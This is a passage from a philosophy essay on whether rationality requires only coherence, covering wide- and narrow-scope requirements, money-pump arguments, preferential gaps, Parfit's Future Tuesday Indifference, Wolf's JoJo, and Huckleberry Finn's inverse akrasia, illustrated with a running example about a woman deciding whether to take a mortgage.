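| Following one's own judgement | If you believe that you ought to do something, and that you will do it if and only if you intend to, you intend to do it. | Ruth believes she ought to ring a mortgage adviser, and will if and only if she intends to, but doesn't intend to. |
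| Transitive preferences | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. | Ruth prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but prefers cocoa to tea. |

The requirement to follow one's own judgement comes from Broome's *Is rationality normative?* (2007), which doesn't explain why the requirement needs the clause about intending. Presumably the clause is there because some things don't depend on intentions. Ruth may believe that she ought to be asleep by eleven, but she can't fall asleep just by intending to. Broome also specifies that the belief must be about "she herself". Ruth might believe that the next person on the co-operative's rota ought to wash up, without realising that she is next. If she therefore didn't intend to wash up, she would be badly informed but not incoherent. Philosophers call a breach of the requirement akrasia, or weakness of will. An example is Huckleberry Finn,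 who believes he should turn in an escaped slave but doesn't.

The four requirements apply to a person's values only indirectly, through what she believes she ought to do and what she prefers, which is a difficulty for step 4. They apply to her actions only through her intentions, so Ruth is still coherent if she sets out for the bank and her bus breaks down. She can also value both independence and give-and-take without violating them, as long as she can decide which matters more when a friend fixes her car.

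The coherence requirements only rule out conflicts. Someone who wanted and believed almost nothing would satisfy them all, and so would someone whose goals were unrelated. Step 4 seems to require more, since it describes a person whose goals express her values. But she could still intend a goal and refuse the only means to it, so she needs to meet the coherence requirements too.

### Three ways out for Ruth

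Suppose that Ruth has seen the figures for house prices. She still intends to buy the house, and she believes that she can do so only by borrowing, but she doesn't intend to borrow. How she should resolve this depends on which part of the means–end requirement is required. Let E be her intention to buy the house, B her belief that she must borrow, M an intention to borrow, and R(…) "rationality requires that …". There are two readings:

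Narrow scope: if E and B, then R(M)

Wide scope: R(if E and B, then M)

On the narrow-scope reading, Ruth already has the intention and the belief, so rationality requires her to intend to borrow. On the wide-scope reading, which Broome has done most to defend, rationality requires only that the whole conditional be true of her. She can make it true in three ways:

- She can accept a loan.
- She can give up the house and go on renting.
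- She can find another way to save, and so stop believing that she has to borrow. If she took in a lodger at 950 a month and saved all the rent, she could reach the 21,300 a year that would buy the house in 25 years.

The wide-scope requirement doesn't favour any of these. The best choice for Ruth depends on how much she minds debt, how much she would mind the lodger, and whether she will still want the house in 25 years.

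Ruth would satisfy the wide-scope requirement if she found another way to save, but she would also satisfy it if she couldn't face the alternatives and so persuaded herself that prices were about to stop rising. Her attitudes may then fit together perfectly, even though she formed the belief badly, through wishful thinking. Broome therefore adds separate rules about which attitudes people may base on which others.

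The main argument for wide scope is that the narrow reading gives crazy beliefs too much authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality gives the example of Ava, an environmentalist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it. If people also ought to be rational, then Ava ought to intend to extinguish human life just because she believes that she ought to. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. On the wide reading, she can satisfy the requirement by dropping the belief. She has the belief, and rationality requires "if belief, then intention", but it doesn't follow in ordinary logic that rationality requires her to form the intention. Broome rejects the extra principle that would make that inference valid.

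Defenders of narrow scope reply that some ways of becoming coherent are better than others. A smoker who believes she ought to quit, but doesn't intend to, could become coherent by deciding that smoking is fine. If her only reason is that she doesn't intend to quit, this looks more like an excuse than reasoning. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, tries to combine the two views. He holds that moving from an incoherent state to a coherent one is always structurally rational, but that in some cases how a person does it also matters.

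The narrow-scope reply is more convincing about the smoker than about Ruth. People often decide not to buy a house because they are unwilling to borrow, and that isn't irrational. A rule that left Ruth no option but to take the loan would be wrong. So the wide-scope reading is probably right about means and ends, even if some ways of bringing one's intentions into line with one's judgement are better than others.

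All four requirements concern a person's attitudes at a single moment. This makes them too strict in one way, since nobody would call Ruth irrational for taking a week to rethink her plans. They are also too lenient, because she could decide to buy the house on Monday, give up the idea on Tuesday and take it up again on Wednesday, all for no reason, and be coherent every day without ever buying anything. Broome and Bratman therefore also accept requirements against abandoning intentions arbitrarily. Such a rule would help explain what was wrong with Ruth's expensive Friday dinner, if she dropped her savings plan that evening and resumed it the next morning.

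### Why be coherent?

Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays, but this leaves open whether anyone has a reason to do so. Broome raises the same question about rationality and distinguishes three possible answers. Strong normativity is the view that if rationality requires you to do something, you ought to do it because rationality requires it. Medium normativity is the view that the requirement always gives you a reason, but other reasons may outweigh it, for instance if having contradictory beliefs would prevent a war. Weak normativity is the view that whenever rationality requires something, there is some reason to do it, though the reason may come from something other than the requirement.

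Broome rejects every argument he considers, even those for weak normativity. He is still inclined to believe that medium normativity is true, and says he may just not be clever enough to explain why.

Niko Kolodny went further in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), arguing that people have no general reason to be coherent. Such a reason is hard to identify. Coherent people may usually get more of what they want, but some of what people want is not worth getting. For example, Jay is much safer if Jo remains incoherent than if Jo becomes coherent by picking up the cleaver.

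Other philosophers have suggested that people need coherence to be agents at all, to govern themselves, or to be intelligible to others. As with Korsgaard's argument about agency, one can doubt that a single lapse in coherence would prevent any of these. One can also doubt that everybody always has a reason to be, say, intelligible to others. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet shown that any of these proposals can overcome both objections.

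Another response is that coherence needs no further justification, just as H. A. Prichard thought moral duties need none. Kolodny objects that pursuing coherence for its own sake would be a kind of fetishism. It would also be an odd way to deliberate. When Ruth considers a mortgage, she thinks about the monthly payments and what would happen if she lost her job, not about how well the loan would fit with her other attitudes.

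Kolodny also argues that bootstrapping is still a problem if there are reasons to be coherent, and that even wide-scope requirements may not prevent it. Suppose Ava can't give up her belief. Then she can be coherent only by forming the terrible intention. If she has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to do something is also a reason to take the only means to it, she has a reason to form the intention. Some philosophers reject that principle about means. Bratman suggests instead that the reason to be coherent does not apply when a person can't change the attitudes involved.

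This problem matters for values people acquire early, because these may be especially hard to lose. If Ruth could never stop believing that she ought to avoid debt, then a reason to be coherent would become a reason to avoid debt. Her upbringing would have given her that reason just by making the belief permanent, even if nothing were wrong with borrowing.

Kolodny still has to explain why calling people irrational seems such a serious criticism. On his "transparency account", incoherent people go against what they themselves believe they have conclusive reason to do. If Ruth believes she ought to ring the adviser, someone who tells her it would be irrational not to ring is only reminding her of what she already believes. The requirement seems to have authority because she thinks she has reasons to ring, although she may be wrong.

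The account works best for weakness of will. It works less well for Ruth's plan to buy a house, because she can intend to buy it, and believe that she must borrow, without believing that she ought to do either. It also doesn't explain why the criticism seems to matter to onlookers, who may not share her opinion about what she ought to do. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the account fails to explain why rationality appears to have authority, and sketches an alternative on which that authority is real.

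### Coherence and reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord instead hold that rationality only ever requires people to respond correctly to the reasons their evidence makes available to them. On this view, incoherence is a sign that someone has failed to do so. For example, nobody's evidence can adequately support both a belief and its opposite, so if a person holds both, we know that at least one is a mistake even before we know which.

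This makes the question "Why be rational?" easy to answer, since nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have reason to do. It also avoids requirements that nobody has reason to meet. A review in *Mind* of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* reports that he finds it unclear what such requirements would be.

Attitudes can clash even when each is reasonable by itself. Ruth has good enough reasons to want the house, but she would also be reasonable not to want it. The same is true of taking out a loan. Her belief that she must borrow to buy the house fits the evidence. So her reasons permit her to intend to buy it, to believe that she must borrow to do so, and to have no intention of borrowing, even though this combination is incoherent.

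The same problem arises with probabilities. Someone's evidence about house prices might permit her to be either 60% or 61% confident that they will rise, and so 40% or 39% confident that they won't. If she is 61% confident that they will rise and 40% confident that they won't, each figure is reasonable on its own, but they add up to 101%.

Lord and Kolodny have both suggested that forming an intention can change a person's reasons. Before Ruth decides to buy the house, borrowing is optional, but her decision gives her a new reason to borrow. This comes close to the bootstrapping that the wide-scope view was meant to prevent. It is less worrying here because her goal was already reasonable, and a defender of the suggestion could deny that wicked goals create reasons too.

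Kiesewetter answers that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources. Ruth may spend her Saturdays viewing houses and pay for a survey of one she will never buy. That would give her a good reason to borrow or to drop the plan. But some intentions that people won't carry out waste almost nothing, and it seems odd that what is wrong with incoherence should depend on how much is wasted.

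In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip argues that coherence and responding to reasons are separate kinds of rationality. He explains what incoherent attitudes have in common by asking what happens when people are fully aware of them. Suppose Ruth says calmly, "I intend to buy the house, I can only do it by borrowing, and I'm not going to borrow", and feels no pressure to change any of this. We would conclude that she only wishes for the house, as she does for her month by the sea, and doesn't intend to buy it. On Worsnip's view, people count as having incoherent attitudes only if they are disposed to revise them when they see the clash.

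This explains Ruth's case well, but the smoker's is harder. She may be fully aware that she believes she ought to quit and doesn't intend to, yet feel no pressure to change either attitude. Worsnip seems to have to say either that this is impossible, which many smokers would deny, or that it isn't incoherent, which many philosophers would deny. He also argues that coherence provides genuine reasons of the ordinary kind, a claim Kiesewetter disputed in a 2023 review.

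In 2020, Daniel Fogal proposed replacing strict requirements of coherence with pressures that vary in strength. Ruth's plan to buy the house puts some pressure on her to borrow, and her belief that she ought to avoid debt puts pressure on her not to. The coherent choice depends on which pressure is stronger. This seems closer to how people experience such conflicts, but it still concerns only how her attitudes bear on one another, so a strong but mistaken belief would put a great deal of pressure on her.

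The strong reading of step 4 is false on Kiesewetter's view and may be false on Worsnip's. Kiesewetter thinks incoherence matters only because it shows that somebody has ignored a reason, and some reasons bear on whether a goal is worth having. Worsnip thinks coherence matters in itself, but that a perfectly coherent person can still be irrational in another way. Only philosophers who identify rationality with coherence, as Broome does, can accept the strong reading, and Broome isn't sure that this kind of rationality gives people any reason to act.

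### Paying to go round in a circle

Decision theorists have a more concrete argument for coherent preferences. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable by a person's own preferences, that leaves her worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the kind of preferences involved with a person who takes sugar in her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and then she prefers three. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one.

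She starts with A, and a dealer charges her 1 for each swap:

| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, one lump | C, three lumps | 1 |
| 2 | C, three lumps | B, two lumps | 2 |
| 3 | B, two lumps | A, one lump | 3 |

She prefers each new cup to the last by enough to pay 1 for it, but after three trades she has the cup she started with and is 3 poorer. The dealer can then repeat the trades. Gustafsson also imagines a professor whose preferences form a similar cycle because he can't settle how to weigh rank against salary, and who pays his dean $20 for each change of contract.

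An obvious objection is that if she knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid being exploited by working backwards from the last one. She knows that if she had B, she would pay to change it for A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and 3 poorer. If she refuses the second swap, she keeps C, which she prefers to A, and has paid only 1. She will therefore make the first swap and stop, having paid 1 for a cup she prefers to the one she had.

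Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, which works even against people with foresight. The agent again starts with A. The dealer first offers to let her keep A if she pays 1. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

She works backwards again. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So refusing B would get her C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B, even after paying 1, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows that she wouldn't refuse them all.

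Such a dealer is unlikely to turn up, but Gustafsson thinks that doesn't matter. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to do this in even one possible situation. Critics doubt that losing money in an imaginary trade could make preferences irrational. Many of them think the pump only reveals a fault that was already there. If so, we still need to explain why circular preferences are a fault. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases.

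Money pumps also don't support every requirement of coherence. There is no obvious way to take money from somebody just because she fails to do what she believes she ought to do. A smoker who believes she ought to quit may have transitive preferences and still prefer smoking.

### Maurice stays at home

Some preferences seem circular but are not. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if he had to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he would go mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences appear to form a circle.

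Maurice can reply that "staying at home" covers two different outcomes. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome is just a quiet holiday. Staying at home when the alternative is the mountains makes him a coward. Once we describe these outcomes separately, his preferences run in a straight line, from most to least preferred:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

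A dealer who tried to pump Maurice might get him to trade home for the mountains, and then the mountains for Rome. But Maurice may well refuse to pay to trade Rome for home, because he has already turned down the mountains and staying at home could now seem cowardly to him. Whether the pump works therefore depends on what he thinks cowardice is.

This is a sensible defence of Maurice, but if everybody could use it, nobody's preferences would ever count as circular. The coffee drinker could say that one lump when the alternative is two is a different outcome from one lump when the alternative is three. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, so his outcomes are different. If the coffee drinker cares only about taste and sugar, she can't rationally care which other cups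 were on the tray, so her outcomes are the same.

Broome thinks this causes trouble for followers of Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think no single preference can be irrational but some patterns of preferences are. Moderate Humeans have to be able to recognise these patterns. To say that the coffee drinker's preferences are circular, they must say that it is irrational to care which cups were on the tray, and in doing so they criticise a single preference.

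Step 4 is a moderate Humean view, so it has the same problem. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends such views. It accepts that Broome's argument may have some force, but argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice includes everything that matters to the person choosing. On this view, Maurice's own concern about cowardice makes the two ways of staying at home different, whether or not he is right to be concerned.

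That is probably the best reply for a defender of step 4, and it makes coherence depend more on values than the four requirements alone would. We can't tell from a list of Maurice's choices whether he is coherent, because we also need to know which differences between outcomes matter to him. To apply Watson's test, we would ask him, when he is calm, whether he thinks courage is part of a good life. The drawback is that someone who sincerely cares which cups were on the tray has no circular preferences either, however silly that concern may be.

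### When neither option is better

Ruth may also be unable to rank two options, such as a mortgaged house and renting without debt, because each is good in a different way. Decision theorists would then call her preferences incomplete, because she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Her preferences were complete earlier, when she gave every outcome a number and so could compare any two.

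*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make her prefer it. But if she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and still have none if somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

People with gaps in their preferences also seem open to exploitation. Suppose Ruth rents a flat for 800 a month and has no preference between staying there and buying a house with a mortgage, and a difference of 50 in the rent wouldn't give her one. She gives up the flat to buy the house. Just before she signs, her old landlord offers her the flat again for 850, as she knew he would. She still has no preference, so she could take the flat. She would then be back in the flat and paying 50 a month more, although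 she never chose an option that she ranked below the other one available at the time.

But nothing forces Ruth to do this. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. She turned down the flat at 800, which she prefers to the same flat at 850, so she refuses the landlord's offer and buys the house. This policy doesn't make her act against any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the flat at 850 to the house.

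Thornley argues that the policy will never hurt Ruth if her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could hurt her only by ruling out B, because she ranks B below A, and leaving her with C, which she ranks below B. But then she would rank C below A as well. Both remaining options would be worse than A, and with foresight she would not have turned A down.

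Thornley was replying to AI safety researchers who claimed that certain theorems prove that agents must maximise expected utility or risk losing things they value for no gain. He examined the theorems they cited and found none that proves this. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One condition is that the preferences are complete, and nothing in the theorem concerns losses. He concluded that these arguments give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences.

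Gustafsson thinks gaps in a person's preferences are irrational, and he rejects this kind of escape. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the person. By that standard, the old rent is irrelevant once Ruth has given up the flat. If a stranger with the same preferences could reasonably rent it for 850, so could she.

It is often a mistake to dwell on what one has already given up, as people do when they sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. But they are letting the past outweigh a preference for leaving, whereas Ruth is using it only to choose between options that she can't rank. That seems harmless, and it saves her 50 a month on the flat. (An observer who saw only her choices might conclude that she had preferred the house all along.)

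Thornley's argument limits what money pumps can establish, though it doesn't help the coffee drinker, whose preferences are circular. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C, and have a gap between A and C. Her preferences would not be transitive, but they would contain no circle for a dealer to exploit. Gustafsson's argument that her preferences must also be transitive assumes that they are complete, so she can resist it if Thornley is right about gaps.

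### What the dealer can't exploit

Money pumps test a person's preferences only against one another. Ruth may prefer renting to a mortgage and Tom the reverse, and neither can be exploited if their other preferences are consistent with this one. The pump also doesn't show the coffee drinker which preference to change. She could decide she cares more about taste than sugar and prefer C to A and B, or decide the opposite and prefer A to both. Either change would stop the dealer from exploiting her, so she has to consider what she values to choose between them.

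The dealer would also make no money from the man in Hume's example, who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, as long as the man's other preferences were consistent with that one. Broome points out that Hume used "reason" to mean a mental faculty, not a reason for or against a preference. So Hume could say that the man's preference is not contrary to reason and still agree that the man ought not to have it.

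## Whether a coherent person can have irrational ends

If rationality requires only coherence, no end is irrational in itself. People can be irrational only by pursuing their ends badly or by having ends that conflict. Hume gave the extreme example of a man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but he wrote so little about the man that it is hard to judge whether he is rational. Later philosophers have described people with odd or vicious ends in more detail, so we can ask whether these people are coherent and whether they seem rational despite their ends.

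### Pain on Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to any pain or pleasure he will have on a future Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. When he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

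Parfit stipulates that the man knows the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. The man prefers the agony simply because it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit says this is no reason at all and concludes that the preference is irrational. If Parfit is right and the man is coherent, step 4 is false.

The man may not be coherent. Say he is due to have a tooth filled on Wednesday, which will hurt a little. On Monday the dentist offers to do it on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, for an extra 10, and he accepts. On Tuesday morning he would gladly pay another 10 to move it back to Wednesday. If the dentist agrees, he has his original appointment and is 20 poorer. If he foresees this on Monday, he may insist on a Tuesday booking that he can't change, and then spend Tuesday morning trying to get out of it.

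Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In one, his preferences change at midnight, as in the dentist example. His earlier selves plot to make sure the Tuesday self suffers, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. Someone who believes in coherence can criticise this without saying anything about the value of avoiding pain, but only if coherence over time counts, because he would not violate the requirements that apply at a single moment.

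In the other version, the man's preferences stay the same even on Tuesdays. This departs from Parfit's description, but it makes him consistent. Street argues that he no longer seems obviously irrational once we imagine him vividly. He feels the pain but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk who can detach from the pain of hot coals, so he doesn't suffer as other people would. Perhaps some odd evolutionary history gave him this weekly cycle. He is strange, but if pain bothers him least on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to see the dentist then.

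*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this is no longer the case Parfit had in mind. If the man were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he may care about how pain feels to him and not about the day. To isolate the day, the post describes a man whose psychology is the same all week and who is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays simply because it is Tuesday. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. On Tuesday the machine may also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. Street's man no longer looks reasonable if he chooses Tuesday, and if he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

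The objection defeats the comparison with the monk, but Street could accept that a consistent man would choose Tuesday and still deny that the man is irrational. The post says only that he intuitively seems irrational. One could add that the preference of Parfit's man is arbitrary because he can't explain it. People who refuse to work on Saturdays also treat one day differently, but few of us call them irrational, because they can explain what the day means to them. Still, everybody's explanations run out at some point, and Ruth may have nothing more to say about why it is good to owe nobody anything.

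The disagreement is really about pain. Parfit thought that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whether or not they care about it in advance. Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what she already values, so a consistent man with no concern about Tuesdays has no such reason. Nobody can settle this by describing the man more carefully, since each side will interpret any description by its own theory. Still, the machine makes Street's position uncomfortable. On Tuesday the man will be begging for the pain to stop, and she has to say that on Monday he had no reason to prevent it. (Nick Bostrom has used the same case to separate intelligence from rationality, which is a different question.)

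### The dictator's son

Parfit's man mostly hurts himself, but Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, describes JoJo, whose ends are terrible for other people. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who gave him a special education and let him watch the daily business of ruling. He took his father as a model, and as an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly says yes.

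JoJo passes Watson's test of valuing, and his values, goals and actions fit together better than most people's. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible for his actions. She was arguing against theories, including Watson's and Frankfurt's, on which people are responsible for actions that express their deepest selves. JoJo acts from his deepest self, but his childhood gave him little chance of acquiring a better one. Wolf thinks responsibility requires sanity, in a special sense that includes the ability to tell right from wrong. If it required people to have created their own selves, nobody would be responsible. Most people didn't choose their values any more than JoJo did, but they can recognise and correct some of their faults. She thinks JoJo's upbringing left him unable to do this.

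This claim about responsibility implies very little about rationality. A toddler who pulls her hand away from a hot stove acts sensibly, though we hold toddlers responsible for hardly anything. A smoker who lights another cigarette while believing he ought to quit is irrational on most accounts, but he is usually responsible for lighting it. So JoJo could be perfectly rational even if nobody should blame him.

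Wolf also relied on how she thought people react to JoJo before they have a theory of responsibility. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on such reactions do not seem to support her. That weakens her argument about blame, but even if everyone agreed on whether JoJo was to blame, that wouldn't tell us whether he was rational.

To show that JoJo is irrational, we would need the further claim that his prisoners' suffering gives him a reason to stop, whatever he values. Williams denied this in a similar case, where he imagined a man who treats his wife brutally and sees nothing wrong with it. We can call this man cruel, selfish and much else, but Williams thought that if nothing in his motivational set would lead him to change, it is false that he has a reason to treat her better. JoJo's prisoners have more serious complaints against him than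 irrationality, and people who find Williams's view shocking may be assuming that "irrational" is the worst thing one can call a person.

Defenders of step 4 can therefore call JoJo rational without approving of him. They can't easily use step 4 as advice about how to live, though, because by that standard he should carry on as before. Suppose he feels pity for a prisoner and can't bring himself to give the order. By his own values this is a lapse, so under step 4 it is a failure of rationality, even though most of us would think it better than anything he had done in years.

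### Huck and Jim

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* describes such a lapse much more fully. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach a free state, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. The people around him have taught him that a slave is property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't, and says that the man is white.

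Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of the bad morality. Huck thinks about what he owes Miss Watson, and about the man who owns Jim's children. When Jim calls him the only friend he has, Huck doesn't think about what friends owe each other. He feels sick and paddles more slowly. So sympathy wins only because Huck is too weak-willed to do what he believes is right. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) observes that, on this reading, sympathy's victory is a triumph of irrationality over reason, even if it is a good thing.

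Bennett doesn't recommend always following one's feelings. If a sick child clings to his mother and screams at the sight of the doctor, she should probably hand him over anyway. Principles also help people to behave decently when they are angry or depressed. But feelings can show people that a principle is intolerable. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and his experiences there made him almost a pacifist. Huck never thinks of revising his principles, and instead concludes that doing right is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest. On the wide-scope reading, he could have become coherent either by turning Jim in or by giving up the belief that he ought to, but he saw only the first way.

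Nomy Arpaly denies that Huck's lie is a triumph of irrationality. She thinks Huck has seen again and again on the raft that Jim is a person like himself, and that this is why he can't betray Jim, though he has never thought it through. He therefore acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call it inverse akrasia when a person does the right thing by acting against her own judgement. They think such people can deserve praise, because praise depends on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the whole personality, not just on what the person would endorse on reflection.

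Arpaly also makes a claim about rationality that doesn't depend on morality. She describes Emily, who is studying for a doctorate in chemistry and believes she ought to finish it. Facts about the work have made Emily restless and unmotivated. Given what she wants from life, these facts are good reasons to leave, but she doesn't recognise them as reasons. One day she quits, thinking she is being foolish. Arpaly holds that Emily may be more rational in quitting than she would have been in following her judgement.

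*Rational Akrasia* (2009) argues that even people who equate rationality with coherence have to accept that acting against one's own judgement can be rational, because someone can be wrong about which choice best fits everything else she believes and wants. The post imagines a new mother who, in a bout of depression, judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it. She can't bring herself to do so, because she loves the child more than she realises. Abandoning the baby would have been consistent with her judgement but would have conflicted with nearly everything else she cares about.

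A reader of the post objected that it must be rational to do what one thinks is rational, since that is one's best guess. The author replied that the mother has misjudged what her own beliefs and desires support, which is more than bad luck about a fact she didn't know. Arpaly distinguishes an account of rationality from an instruction manual. It can be true that someone would have done best to go against her better judgement, but "Go against your better judgement" is useless as advice, because anyone who followed it would be relying on her judgement that she should.

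Step 4 can accommodate Emily, because quitting serves things she values, but Huck's case is harder. If somebody calmly asked him what a good person would do, he would say to turn Jim in. By Watson's test, the slave-owners' morality is part of Huck's values, and his sympathy for Jim is a mere want, like the squash player's urge to hit his opponent. If step 2 counts only goals that express a person's values, then helping Jim does not count in Huck's favour.

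A defender could widen "values" to include whatever a person cares about deeply, whether or not she would defend it. That would cover Huck's sympathy, but it might also cover Ruth's wince at the word "mortgage" and the aversion to divorce that Watson's man learned by habit. Huck's sympathy seems different because it responds to something true and important about Jim, whereas Ruth would wince however safe the loan was. But coherence alone can't account for this difference, which is about reasons.

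### How far to trust Huck's heart

Two critics doubt that Huck is a real case of what Arpaly describes. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, cites the version of the scene that Twain prepared for an 1895 reading tour. Twain added a line in which Huck, paddling away from the raft, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If Huck had no settled judgement by the time he lied, he didn't act against one.

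Holton also finds it hard to believe that anyone could respond to moral reasons so consistently without suspecting it. He accepts that people can do something skilfully without knowing they do it. Most cyclists, for instance, don't know that they normally steer briefly to the right before turning left. But that happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck can see how he treats Jim and has days on a raft to wonder why.

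In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) points to the last part of the novel, where Jim is locked in a cabin. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer, who secretly knows Jim is already legally free, spends three weeks turning the rescue into an adventure story. The boys fill the cabin with rats and snakes. They hide a piece of metal in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke thinks Huck probably never saw Jim as an equal. He may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves. That would explain the lie to the slave hunters just as well, so we can't tell from the lie whether Huck was responding to the right reason.

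Neither criticism refutes Arpaly's general claim, and Clarke doesn't dispute that people can deserve praise for acting against their judgement. But feelings seem to be a less reliable check on principles than Bennett hoped, because a bad upbringing can shape people's sympathies as well as their principles. Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children but shows no sympathy for the children. Bennett also described Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as a man who felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle. Holton replies that there is no evidence of this sympathy. In the speech that Bennett quoted, Himmler told his officers that they owed decency and loyalty only to people of their own blood.

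### Aristotle's student

Huck blames his failure on his childhood: "a body that don't get started right when he's little, ain't got no show". Aristotle also thought that an early start was essential. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that students need to have grown up with good habits to benefit from lectures on what is noble and just (book I, chapter 4). A student with a good upbringing already has the starting points of the subject or can easily get them. People become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, so the habits of childhood make all the difference (II.1). Argument has little effect on people who live by their passions, so the student's soul first needs preparation, like soil before sowing, to enjoy and hate the right things (X.9).

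Myles Burnyeat explains how this preparation might work in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980). For Aristotle, a well-brought-up student already knows *that* certain acts are noble or just, and the lectures help her understand *why*. Burnyeat argues that she learned the first part through practice. You can take somebody's word that skiing is enjoyable, but you have to learn to ski to find out for yourself. Similarly, a child who shares her toys because an adult tells her to may come to enjoy sharing, and so discover that there is something good in it. Ruth, who is starting later in life than Aristotle recommended, is attempting much the same thing at the co-operative.

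On this view, training a child's feelings can teach her something. Watson contrasted values with aversions that people acquire by habit and can't defend. Aristotle's student can't yet fully defend her view either, but Burnyeat would say that she has learned something true and is ready for the explanation. Whether a habit is a blind reaction or the beginning of knowledge depends on whether such an explanation exists.

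John McDowell developed a similar idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which treats virtue as an ability to perceive what a situation requires. Suppose a man jokes too much at a party. A kind guest might notice that he is miserable and see this as a reason to leave early with him. Another guest might know just as well that he is miserable and see no reason to do anything. McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what the kind guest knows as a set of rules. If he is right, we can't give the other guest a list of premises and expect him to work out the rest. That guest lacks an ability that people normally acquire by growing up among others who have it.

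In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), McDowell used this idea against Williams, who held that people have only the reasons they could reach by sound deliberation from their existing motivations. McDowell replied that someone whose upbringing went wrong may have reasons that such deliberation would not reveal. He might come to see them only through something like a conversion, which wouldn't be reasoning but could still leave him seeing matters correctly.

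This gives upbringing a different role from the one it has in step 3. On the instrumental view, JoJo's father gave him unusual goals, and he may pursue them as rationally as a kind man pursues his. On McDowell's view, his father failed to teach him to notice something, as if he had never learned to hear when a note is out of tune. People might then have much the same reasons whatever their upbringing, but differ greatly in their ability to see them. Wolf means something close to this when she says that JoJo isn't sane. But neither Ruth nor Tom need be blind to something in the same way. Her family may have taught her to notice how vulnerable debtors are, and his may have taught him to notice what a loan makes possible. Both considerations could be real reasons.

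### Who had a good upbringing?

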